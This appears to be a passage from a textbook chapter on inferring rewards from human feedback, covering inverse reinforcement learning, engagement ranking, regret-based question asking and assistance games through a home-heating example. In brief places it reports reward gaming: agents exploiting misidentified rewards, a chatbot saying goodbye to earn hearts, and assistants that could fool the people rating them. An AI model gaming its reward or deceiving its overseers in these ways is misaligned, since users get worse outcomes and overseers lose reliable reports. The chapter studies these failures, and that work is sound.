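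In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Tien and colleagues found that in several simulated tasks, learned rewards predicted new comparisons with very little error, but agents that optimised them behaved badly. Irrelevant features, mistakes in the preferences and missing information about the state all made this more likely. Optimisation led the agents into situations that the comparisons hadn't covered, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

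The Meta chatbot that learned to say goodbye in order to earn hearts is a more recent example with real users.

Reading the weights can help check a learned reward when its formula is short. In Tucker and colleagues' fitted balance formula, two of the four penalties had negative average weights. One of these implied that wearers slightly preferred their centre of mass to miss its target. Few designers would write that by hand, and it may be an accident of fitting four weights to a small number of choices. A neural network with thousands of weights can't be checked this easily.

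The more direct remedy is to ask about pairs that separate the possible reasons for a preference. Comparing a warm, quiet evening with a cold, noisy one would expose a learned reward that gives credit only for noise. To find this pair, the designer has to suspect the fan already, or let the controller optimise the learned reward briefly and ask the occupant about the result. The occupant would reject a cold night with the fan running, and the next round of fitting would correct the weight on noise.

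Exoskeleton researchers also limit the effect of a wrong weight by restricting every setting to a safe range. Ramella and colleagues kept the peak torque between 5 and 8 newton-metres, a range they had chosen for comfort, so even a badly mistaken reward could not lead to a peak torque outside it.

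## Inferring the reward from what users do

An occupant who is tired of comparing evenings will still turn up the thermostat when the room is cold. This is an *override*, a manual correction of what the system did. Overrides take no extra effort from the user, and they reflect real discomfort. But it is hard to tell what an action, or the lack of one, shows about the reward.

### Overrides and silence

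*The Neural Network House* (Mozer, 1998) describes a home control system called ACHE that ran in a converted schoolhouse in Colorado. Like the Neurothermostat from the same project, ACHE minimises the sum of energy and discomfort costs, both measured in dollars. Its lighting controller incurs a discomfort cost whenever the occupant changes its setting.

When someone first enters a room, the controller leaves the light off. If the occupant turns it on, the controller tries the lowest brightness next time and raises it after each further correction. It finds an acceptable level within three or four visits. Occasionally it also tries a dimmer light than the one it rates best. If the occupant doesn't object, the controller lowers its estimate of the penalty for the dimmer setting, which eventually becomes the default.

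An occupant who doesn't adjust the dimmer light may be content with it, but they may also not have noticed the change, or they may have a sleeping baby on their lap. A guest may not know where the control is. ACHE keeps counting a room as occupied after movement stops, until someone moves in a neighbouring room that was empty. A person dozing on the sofa would therefore count as accepting the light.

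Even an alert occupant won't correct a small annoyance if correcting it is more trouble. Suppose getting up to change the light is a nuisance worth 5 cents, the dimness bothers the occupant by 4 cents an evening, and the dimmer setting saves 1 cent of electricity. The occupant leaves the light alone, so the controller records a saving of 1 cent and no discomfort, while the occupant is 3 cents worse off. The lack of a correction shows only that the discomfort is below 5 cents, and a controller that keeps testing will push the discomfort in every room towards that limit. If a remote control on the sofa cuts the nuisance to 1 cent, the lack of a correction becomes much better evidence of comfort.

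*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) gives a general method for interpreting such evidence. The designer lists the options the person had, including doing nothing, and assumes the person chose among them approximately rationally. The designer can then use the noisy-choice rule for overrides as well as comparisons.

Suppose a brighter light would be worth 1 to a dissatisfied occupant and 0 to a contented one, and changing it takes an effort of 2. The rule gives the dissatisfied occupant a 27% chance of overriding and the contented one a 12% chance. If the program initially assigns both equal probability, an override raises the probability of dissatisfaction to 69%, but an evening without one lowers it only to 45%. Ten evenings without an override would lower it to 13% if each were independent evidence, but they aren't independent when the occupant is a guest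 who can't find the control.

How someone intervenes is also informative. Milli points out that people may switch a robot off to avert a disaster but correct it when the problem is less serious. An occupant who unplugs a heating controller is probably more upset than one who turns the heat up by a degree.

### Inverse reinforcement learning, step by step

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses whole sequences of actions to infer the reward that a person appears to pursue. Li and de Rijke (2017), in *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, applied it to the logs of an archaeological museum where visitors could explore displays in any order:

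1. Describe the situations. Each one combined the topic of a display (eight topics, such as food and death), which of its three objects the visitor was looking at, and whether the visit lasted under 30 seconds, 30 to 90 seconds, or longer. This gives 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 situations.
2. Define the actions and what they lead to. An action was choosing the next topic, and the researchers counted how often each situation followed.
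3. Choose a form for the reward. They used a weighted sum of 14 features, one for each topic, object position and length of visit.
4. Calculate how much of each feature real visitors encountered in an average session, with later encounters counting for less.
5. Guess some weights and predict how visitors with those weights would behave. The researchers used a method called maximum entropy, in which the probability of a route is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward.
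6. Compare the prediction with the logs. If real visitors saw more about food than predicted, raise the weight on food. Repeat until the two agree.

For a single choice, the last two steps are easy to do by hand. Suppose 80% of visitors choose food over the army. Equal weights predict 50%, so the weight on food has to rise. When it is 1.39 higher than the weight on the army, the predicted odds are e^1.39, or 4 to 1, which matches the observed 80%.

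Li and de Rijke had about 21,000 sessions, of which 4,694 contained both interactions and the visitor's age. They fitted separate rewards for adults and children. The table shows four of the eight topics, with two added columns showing the weights after subtracting each group's average topic weight.

| Topic | Adults | Children | Adults, relative to average | Children, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
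| Food | 1.36 | 1.50 | +0.84 | +0.62 |
| Army | 0.68 | 0.46 | +0.16 | −0.42 |
| Death | 0.13 | 0.65 | −0.39 | −0.23 |
| Architecture | −0.71 | 0.27 | −1.23 | −0.62 |

Li and de Rijke attribute the children's higher weight on death to curiosity about scary things. But the children's weights are higher for seven of the eight topics, and that general difference means little because every situation has exactly one topic. Adding the same number to all eight weights adds a constant to every step, which leaves the predicted routes unchanged among sessions of equal length. When the weights are measured relative to each group's average, the gap on death shrinks from about 0.5 to less than 0.2, while the gap on the army is nearly 0.6.

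The experiment was preliminary and didn't test whether the weights predict what new visitors do. The weights also don't show why people went where they did. If the food display were next to the entrance, food could get a high weight even if no one was especially interested in it.

Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, also redesign the system around the inferred reward. Their program uses the logs to infer what users want, then changes how the system responds so that users can get more of it. The new version has to keep necessary steps in order, since a travel site can't take payment before the user has chosen a hotel. After users adapt to the new version, the program repeats the process with fresh logs.

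They tested this on simulated systems with 64 states. When each action could lead to any of eight states, the average value to users rose from 1.98 to 4.04 if the users behaved optimally. It still reached 3.41 when 60% of the recorded sessions came from users who acted against their own interests. With 32 possible next states, the reward was harder to infer, and the value rose from 1.50 to only 2.45 with optimal users and to only 1.92 with the mixed group.

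These simulated users shared one fixed reward, as the method assumes. Li and colleagues also assume that people who keep using a system are getting something from it, but a caller who is stuck in a telephone menu keeps using it too.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle the reward

More logs would not remove the deepest ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that very different combinations of wants and decision-making can produce identical behaviour. Suppose an occupant turns up the heating every evening:

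| What the occupant wants | How the occupant chooses | What the controller should do |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth (reward R) | Always picks the best option | Heat the house |
| Cold (reward −R) | Always picks the worst option | Let the house cool |
| Nothing in particular (reward 0) | Turns the dial out of habit | Save gas |

All three explanations predict every turn of the dial. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the perverse occupant is just the rational one with two minus signs added. A true description of a real person, with particular habits and lapses of memory, would be much longer than any of the three. A designer can choose between the explanations only by assuming something that can't be inferred from the behaviour, for example that people who say they are cold usually want to be warmer.

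Less extreme mismatches between what occupants do and what they want are common. An occupant who comes home to a cold house may set the thermostat to 28 degrees because they mistakenly believe the room will reach 21 faster. A program that assumes the occupant understands the furnace will infer that they prefer 28 degrees.

Skalse and Abate have studied mathematically how much such errors matter, and conclude that even a mildly wrong model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The discount factor, for example, is easy to get wrong. Suppose the occupant of a heavy stone house pays 1 for heat today to be warm at the same time tomorrow, 96 quarter-hour steps later. A program that assumes γ = 0.99 will infer that tomorrow's warmth is worth at least 2.6. If the occupant's discount factor is really 0.999, the warmth need only be worth 1.1.

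Even a correct model of the person leaves a range of possible rewards. Among the three heating policies compared earlier, night setback was best for any weight on comfort between 2 and 6. Watching an occupant choose it every night for ten years would not narrow that range, but a change in conditions would. If the price of energy doubled and the occupant still chose night setback, the weight would have to be between 4 and 6. If they switched to the frugal policy, it would be between 2 and 4.

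### Driving and being driven

Designers of self-driving cars have often used inverse reinforcement learning to copy a driver's style, assuming that people want to be driven the way they drive. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator.

The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, their own and another participant's. The researchers didn't tell them that their own style was included, and they changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles that could have given it away. They measured how defensive a style was using quantities such as the distance to the car in front and the speed on turns.

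On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of four tests. On each test, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify which style that was. In defensiveness, the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. One student rode in a car that was replaying their own driving and said it left more room than they would have.

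The result is suggestive but not strong. The statistical analysis treated about 60 choices as independent although they came from only 15 students, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The difference was significant on only two of the four tests, and on another the students tended to choose a style more aggressive than their own. The simulator also didn't move, so the students couldn't feel the braking.

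Still, there is good reason to expect a gap. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. Copying someone's behaviour can also copy the effects of effort that the system doesn't have to make. If an occupant used to spend winter mornings at 16 degrees because lighting the stove was a chore, a controller that learns from those mornings will keep them that cold even though it can start the heating effortlessly.

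Demonstrations may work better as a starting point. In an experiment that Milli describes, they were the most useful feedback early on, when the program knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning it.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Many social networks rank posts by *engagement*, predicting which ones a user will like, reply to, share or linger over. This treats engagement as evidence of what people want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked that assumption against what 806 users of Twitter (now X) said they wanted.

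For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then judged all the tweets in random order. The effects below compare the ranked tweets with the recent ones and are given in standard deviations, which measure how much the recent tweets varied.

| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
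|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about their political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of +0.06 would move an average tweet from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, and −0.18 would move it to the 43rd. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. By that measure users preferred the ranking, but when asked, they barely preferred it overall and liked its choice of political tweets less.

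Milli and colleagues also built an alternative list from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter chose, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection. A reward based on stated wishes could therefore please each reader and still spread hostility. Breaking ties in favour of non-hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

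This alternative list was exploratory and was drawn from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them selected for engagement. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than the Twitter users in a national survey.

A newer study suggests that the type of engagement matters. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the values expressed in posts in the feeds of 715 American users, then compared them with the values those users said they held, such as caring or tradition. Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

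The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slightly positive match for Republicans. Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that fitted the user's values, but replies did not, perhaps because people often reply to object.

Replies made up 6.8% of the interactions that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other interaction counted the same as a like, replies would supply about two thirds of the total score. This would help explain why people see more of what they argue with. But the researchers didn't test this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

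Temptation can also make people's choices conflict with their wishes. Someone who asks their partner not to buy biscuits may still eat them whenever there are some in the cupboard. Milli's thesis proves that a program which treats this person as simply rational can't recover the original wish from what they eat, and has to learn from choices about what goes into the cupboard. For a heating controller, a spending limit that the occupant sets in September may be better evidence of their considered preferences than how they set the dial on a cold night in January.

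For social media, Milli proposes using one rare but clear signal, a click on "don't show me this", to learn what the other signals mean. If people often reply to posts like the ones they hide, the program can learn that a reply is weak evidence of liking a post. The method was tried on Twitter with millions of users, but whether it captured what people value was checked only qualitatively.

### Predicting satisfaction from logs

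Another approach is to survey some users and learn which measurable events predict their satisfaction. *PARADISE*, a framework from the 1990s for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, does this with a regression. People use a system, such as a telephone service for train times, and then answer a questionnaire. The regression finds the weights that best predict their satisfaction from the success and the costs of each conversation:

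performance = α × N(κ) − w₁N(c₁) − w₂N(c₂) − …

The costs c include things like the number of repetitions. N expresses each quantity as standard deviations above or below its average, so that seconds and repetitions can go into the same sum. The measure of success, κ (kappa), corrects for lucky guesses. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) gives it as

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is how often the system's record of the request agrees with what the caller wanted, and P(E) is the agreement expected by chance. If the system gets 90% of the details right and chance would give 25%, κ is 0.65 / 0.75, or 0.87.

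Once fitted, the formula can serve as a reward because it scores every logged conversation without another questionnaire. Suppose the weight on success, α, is 0.5 and the weight on repetitions is 0.3. A call with success one standard deviation above average and repetitions two standard deviations above average scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. An average call scores 0, so the system would learn to trade a little success for much less repetition.

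*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that a formula for predicting user satisfaction, fitted to one dialogue system, varied widely in accuracy when applied to others. The formula also couldn't distinguish between groups of users. For example, a first-time caller may welcome a question such as "Did you say Tuesday?" that irritates someone who calls every day. The survey describes other models that estimate satisfaction after each exchange, which would help a learning system identify which question caused the irritation.

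Another problem with optimising the formula is that κ can be calculated only when the correct answer is known. Researchers know it in a laboratory because they assign each caller a task, but with a real caller the system has only its own record of what the person wanted. If the designer drops κ and keeps the costs, the system can earn a high reward by accepting the first thing it hears and ending the call.

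### Signals from the body

Bodily signals might reveal discomfort that a person doesn't bother to report. For example, electrodes on the scalp can detect an *error-related potential*, a change in voltage that occurs a fraction of a second after someone notices a mistake. A robot can treat each detection as a penalty, so the person only has to watch.

Detection is unreliable, but a learner can tolerate some random error. Suppose a detector responds to 80% of mistakes and also to 20% of correct actions. If one action in ten is a mistake, 18 of every 26 detections are false alarms. But if each detection carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 0.8 for a wrong action and 0.2 for a right one, so the robot can learn to tell them apart by repeating them. This method fails if a correct action regularly surprises people. For example, a robot could learn to avoid a useful shortcut because it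 looks like a mistake at first.

For heating, wearable sensors are more practical. Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, used data from 14 people who had worn sensors during everyday life and reported whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither. For each person, they trained a model to predict this from heart rate, skin temperature, the temperature near the body and the weather. A learning controller then received the reward

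w₁ × P(no change wanted) − w₂ × size of adjustment − w₃ × (1 if the action changed) − w₄ × energy

where P is the model's prediction after the controller has acted.

The predictions were right about 72% of the time with the best set of inputs, but most people wanted no change most of the time. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, averaged only about 0.12 across the 14 people. For one person, the model was right 89% of the time with a kappa of 0, as it would be if it always predicted "no change".

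The controllers had the same weakness. One left the temperature alone in 98% of its decisions. Its actions matched people's recorded preferences 69% of the time, but its kappa was slightly below 0. Another matched only 44% of the time but had a kappa of 0.13, because it responded more often when people wanted a change. A designer who looked only at accuracy would choose the first controller, even though it rarely helps people who are cold.

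Ihianle and colleagues tested the controllers in a proxy environment, not on people, because the data contained no indoor temperatures, thermostat settings or energy use. Each action changed a simulated temperature, and the comfort model predicted how the person would feel about it. The same model supplied both the controller's reward and its comfort score, so a controller that exploited the model's mistakes would appear to keep people comfortable. Researchers could catch this by testing a controller in a heated room, asking people at random times how they feel, and comparing their answers with the model's predictions.

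## Acting and asking while the reward is uncertain

Even after a winter of an occupant's answers and overrides, a heating controller can only narrow the reward to a range of plausible ones, and it must still decide whether to run the furnace tonight. It can act on the information it has or first ask the occupant another question.

### Two rules for choosing a policy

Suppose a unit of comfort is worth c dollars to the occupant, and the controller has only a range for c, from 0 to 3. Full heating for an evening gives 10 units of comfort and uses $12 of gas, so it is worth 10c − 12 dollars. Moderate heating gives 4 units and uses $3 of gas, so it is worth 4c − 3. Leaving the furnace off is worth 0. Full heating is best if c is above 1.5, moderate heating if c is between 0.75 and 1.5, and leaving the furnace off if c is below 0.75.

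One standard rule is to maximise expected reward. The designer assigns a probability to each value of c, and the controller picks the policy with the highest average reward. If every value from 0 to 3 is equally likely, the average c is 1.5, and full and moderate heating tie at $3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that following this rule is the same as planning with the average reward function. A controller with c fixed at 1.5 will therefore heat the house in the same way as one that treats every value from 0 to 3 as equally likely.

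The other rule, minimising *maximum regret*, requires only the range of possible values for c. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy for the true c, and its maximum regret is its largest regret for any c in that range.

| Policy | Value if c = 0 | Value if c = 3 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full heating | −12 | 18 | 12 |
| Moderate heating | −3 | 9 | 9 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 18 |

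This rule chooses moderate heating because it has the smallest maximum regret. A controller that can mix policies can do better by using full heating on one evening in three and moderate heating on the other two. This mix is worth 6c − 6 on average, which lowers the maximum regret to 6.

An older and more cautious rule, *maximin*, picks the policy with the best worst case. Here that means leaving the furnace off, because the other two policies lose money if the occupant doesn't care about warmth. Regret avoids this by comparing each policy with the best the controller could have done under the same reward.

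In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) defend the regret rule on practical grounds. It is hard to specify a sensible probability distribution over the utilities of a large and varied group of users, but upper and lower bounds are easier to obtain. Maximum regret also gives the user a guarantee about how far a decision can fall short of the best one. They report that clients of automated purchasing tools disliked having only probabilistic assurance that they weren't missing a better deal.

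They also acknowledge that adding an option the rule would never pick can change its choice. Suppose the occupant buys electric heaters, and full heating plus the heaters is worth 20c − 36. The rule rejects this new policy because it loses $36 if c is 0. But the policy would be worth $24 if c were 3, which raises the maximum regret of moderate heating to $15, while that of full heating stays at $12. The rule now chooses full heating, although the values of full and moderate heating haven't changed. Maximizing expected reward avoids this problem, but it depends on probabilities that the designer may have made up.

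### What an answer is worth

The controller could ask the occupant whether c is above 1.5, in practice by offering a choice between two evenings with different bills. If the answer is yes, full heating is best for every remaining value of c, so the maximum regret falls to 0. If it is no, moderate heating and leaving the heating off each have a maximum regret of 3.

Under the uniform distribution, the two answers are equally likely. After a yes, the average c is 2.25 and full heating is worth $10.50. After a no, the average c is 0.75, and moderate heating and off are both worth $0. The expected value is therefore $5.25 if the controller asks and $3 if it doesn't. The difference, $2.25, is the *value of information*, and the controller should ask only if the occupant's lost time and annoyance amount to less than that.

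A second question can be worth much less. If the occupant answers no to the first, asking whether c is above 0.75 is worth another $0.75, because the answer would determine whether the controller should choose moderate heating or off. If each question costs the occupant $1, the controller should ask the first and skip the second, even though it is still uncertain which of the two policies is better.

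Wrong answers also lower the value of asking. If the occupant answers the first question wrongly 10% of the time, the answer is worth $1.80 instead of $2.25. The regret rule doesn't adjust gradually. If any answer might be wrong, answers can't rule out any value of c, so the maximum regret stays at 9. If the controller instead treats every answer as certain, an occupant with a c of 0 who says yes by mistake will lose $12 every evening.

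Judging questions one at a time can also lead a controller to ask too little, as Boutilier (2002) warned in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*. Suppose running a fan heater at dawn is worth $6 to an occupant who hates cold mornings and sleeps through noise, and −$8 to anyone else. The two traits are independent, and each has a 50% chance. After one yes, the heater's expected value is still −$1, so neither question alone would change the decision to leave the heater off, and each appears to be worth nothing. But if the controller asks about cold mornings and then, after a yes, about noise, it has a one-in-four chance of gaining $6. This plan is worth $1.50 and takes 1.5 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if each question costs less than $1.

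Boutilier treats the conversation with the user as a decision process. The hidden state is the user's utility function, each question is an action with a penalty, and the final choice ends the process. A solution gives the best question to ask after any series of answers. Exact solutions are infeasible to compute because there are infinitely many possible utility functions, so he uses approximations.

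### Choosing questions by regret

A heating controller makes a long series of decisions, so its regret is harder to calculate than in the three-policy example. Regan and Boutilier start with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for every combination of state and action. The bounds can come from the designer, earlier answers or the user's behaviour. Their program then works as follows:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of possible rewards.
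2. Search all the rewards within the bounds for the one under which this policy loses most to a rival policy.
3. If that loss is larger than any on the list, add the new reward to the list and go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

The reward in step 2 has to stay the same over time. Otherwise the search could treat an 18-degree room as worthless on Monday and valuable on Tuesday, which would make every policy look worse than it could be. Step 2 is slow, and the exact calculation was feasible only for small problems. A faster approximation estimated minimum regret with an average error of well under 10%.

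The program then chooses a question. A simple strategy is to find the reward with the widest range and ask whether it lies in the upper or lower half. A better strategy first weights each reward's range by how often the current policy, or the rival from step 2, reaches the state and takes the action that the reward applies to. The value of a warm attic may be almost unknown, but if neither policy ever heats the attic, an answer about it can't reduce the maximum regret.

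Regan and Boutilier tested both strategies on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. With the better strategy, they found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and a provably optimal one after fewer than 100. The ranges still had 67.8% of their original combined width. The simple strategy cut the width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly, because the additional information it gathered about the rewards was less useful for choosing a policy.

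They also tried a larger problem, with 900 combinations of state and action, in which a program divides computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations.

A program answered the questions in these tests, and its answers were always correct. A hundred questions would be a lot for a person, especially about a problem with only ten states, and participants in Hui and Boutilier's toolbar study tired well before that. A home controller would do better to ask about the few weights in a formula, although it would depend on the formula having the right terms.

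### A thousand hours of simulated heating

An occupant can judge a chilly room more easily while sitting in it. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, applied this idea to a controller that decides every hour how to heat or cool a house and whether to ask the occupant a question. The questions have the relative-value form, such as what saving would make a one-degree change acceptable for an hour. In their model, a question takes less effort to answer and gets a more accurate answer when it concerns conditions that the occupant is experiencing or has felt recently. Questions about two nearly identical conditions take more effort because the occupant has trouble telling them apart.

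The controller fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates the reward in every condition and the uncertainty of each estimate. Each hour, it considers one question, which compares the likely outcomes of its best and second-best actions. It draws ten plausible answers from the model, calculates how much each would improve its policy, and averages the gains. If the average gain is larger than the penalty for asking, it asks the question.

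The users were simulated, with randomly drawn comfort preferences, while the weather and electricity prices came from Austin, Texas. The table shows average results over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions.

| Strategy | Questions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the reward from the start | 0 | $1,248 |
| Asks only when worthwhile | about 180 | $892 |
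| Asks every hour, up to 200 times | 200 | $861 |
| Asks every hour | 1,000 | $664 |
| Leaves heating and cooling off | 0 | $514 |

Asking every hour led to slightly better control. It earned about $1,012 in comfort and savings before subtracting the cost of questions, compared with $951 for asking selectively. But the annoyance from its questions cost $348 instead of $58, and that $290 increase outweighed the $61 gain.

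The simple cap of 200 questions earned only 3% less than the full calculation, but Perrault and Boutilier had set it near the average number of questions that the selective controller asked. A designer without that number could easily choose a worse cap. The capped controller also did badly in a longer test where winter changed to summer after 500 hours, because it had already used up its limit of 250 questions. The selective controller asked more questions after the change to summer, but it didn't ask more when winter returned because it still had a good model of winter preferences.

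Perrault and Boutilier also compared the strategies with future rewards discounted by 1% an hour. The selective controller scored 64.6 and the capped one 55.0, slightly below the 57.3 for leaving everything off. At that discount rate, a comfortable evening a week away counts for less than a fifth of one now. Few occupants are that impatient, so the undiscounted totals are a better guide to a whole winter.

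The study shows that the calculation works if its assumptions about people are right, but not how much the questions would bother real occupants. The selective controller asked about 44 questions in the first 100 hours, or more than ten a day, at an assumed average cost of 32 cents each. If each question cost about $2.10 more than assumed, the controller would do no better than one that never turned on the heating. The comparison also leaves out an ordinary thermostat set to a fixed temperature, which asks no questions and would probably do better than leaving the heating off.

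### A written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a formula has also told the controller something about the reward, though less than the formula seems to say. Inverse reward design, the method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, asks which true rewards would have led a competent designer to write this formula, given the conditions in which the designer tested it. It assumes that

P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

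where V is the true reward of the behaviour that the written formula produces in the test conditions, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards.

Suppose a designer tests a heating formula in a mild autumn and forgets to penalise frozen pipes. The formula produces the same behaviour in autumn whether a burst pipe costs $0 or $5,000, so it is equally good evidence for either cost. The controller should treat the missing penalty as unknown, not zero.

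A controller that simply maximises expected reward doesn't benefit from this uncertainty. If it assigns equal probability to a bonus for frost and a penalty of the same size, the two average to zero and it ignores the frost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample plausible reward functions and choose the behaviour with the best worst-case reward across the sample.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a simulated robot crossing a grid. The reward it was given covered dirt, grass and a target, but the test maps also contained lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even when it had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.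 No people wrote rewards for these tests.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the designer shifts the measurements so that one action scores zero under every reward, the robot will choose that action unless another beats it under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the robot's average behaviour in training. A heating controller built this way would tend to fall back on what it did during testing, much as it would if it were penalised for unfamiliar behaviour.

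This caution can also make a system miss benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. Similarly, if a household installs solar panels after the designer has finished testing, the controller might refuse to warm the house with free electricity at noon. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential, because the answers can distinguish gold from lava.

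The same idea can make rewards easier to write. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment and treated each reward as evidence about a single true reward. An occupant could tune one heating formula for a frosty week and another for a mild one, without finding numbers that suit both.

Their user studies covered a grid world and a robot arm that had to avoid a person and fragile objects. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them, and led to 70% less regret in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. However, as in Rani and colleagues' study, participants in the grid world already knew which behaviour they were supposed to produce.

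### Assistance games

The methods so far treat learning about the reward and acting on it as separate tasks. An *assistance game* combines them. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. Asking a question is one of the assistant's possible actions, and it is worthwhile whenever the answer improves the assistant's later actions. The assistant can also learn about the reward from the person's ordinary actions.

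Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive. An assistant that learns from approval can gain by fooling the person who rates it, but an assistance game scores the assistant on the person's actual goal. This works in training because the researchers supply the goals and can check the results. A heating company can't do the same for occupants whose goals it doesn't know.

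They tested the approach in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person has a house in mind, and the assistant sees the person's moves but not the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing because most of its attempts to help early in training were wrong and lost points. The best of four versions built 7% of the house. AssistanceZero learns to predict the goal separately from choosing actions, and its assistant built 27% in the same test.

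Real people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert, and needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

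That success depended on a realistic model of how people build. Models that assumed nearly perfect play finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%, and they predicted players' actions poorly. The researchers got better results by combining planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions from five people. A model for heating would have to include guests who can't find the thermostat and people who set it to 28 degrees to warm the room faster. The players also had a specific house to copy, so they always knew which blocks were wrong.

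Even a simple assistance game can leave a person unable to correct the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a block-building robot, and two radiators can illustrate the same problem. Suppose the occupant wants either the study turned up two steps or the study and the bedroom turned up one step each. The occupant makes the first change and the controller makes the second. The controller initially gives the study-only goal a probability of 20%.

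An occupant who wants only the study heated will certainly turn up the heat there first. One who wants both rooms heated might start with either, so the controller expects them to choose the study half the time. When the occupant turns up the study, the odds that they want only the study therefore double from 1:4 to 1:2. That is a probability of only 33%, so the controller still turns up the bedroom. If the occupant turns up the bedroom instead, the controller becomes certain that they want both rooms. An occupant who wants only the study therefore gets a warm bedroom whatever they do first. This problem arises whenever the initial probability that they want only the study is below one third, and assuming that the occupant is more rational doesn't help.

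Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the controller assume the occupant chooses actions in order to be understood. An occupant who wanted both rooms turned up would start with the bedroom, because that leaves no doubt. If the occupant starts with the study instead, the controller can infer from that one action that the occupant wants only the study turned up. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategies for both players.

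But occupants may not know the convention. If nobody uses it, the new controller is wrong about everyone who wants both rooms and happens to start with the study. That is 40% of all occupants, while the original controller is wrong about 20%. The new controller makes fewer mistakes only if more than half of the people who want both rooms deliberately start with the bedroom. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the new controller responds more to people's actions even when its model of them is wrong, which gives people more control over the outcome. That is an advantage for someone learning how the system reacts, but less of one for a guest staying one night.

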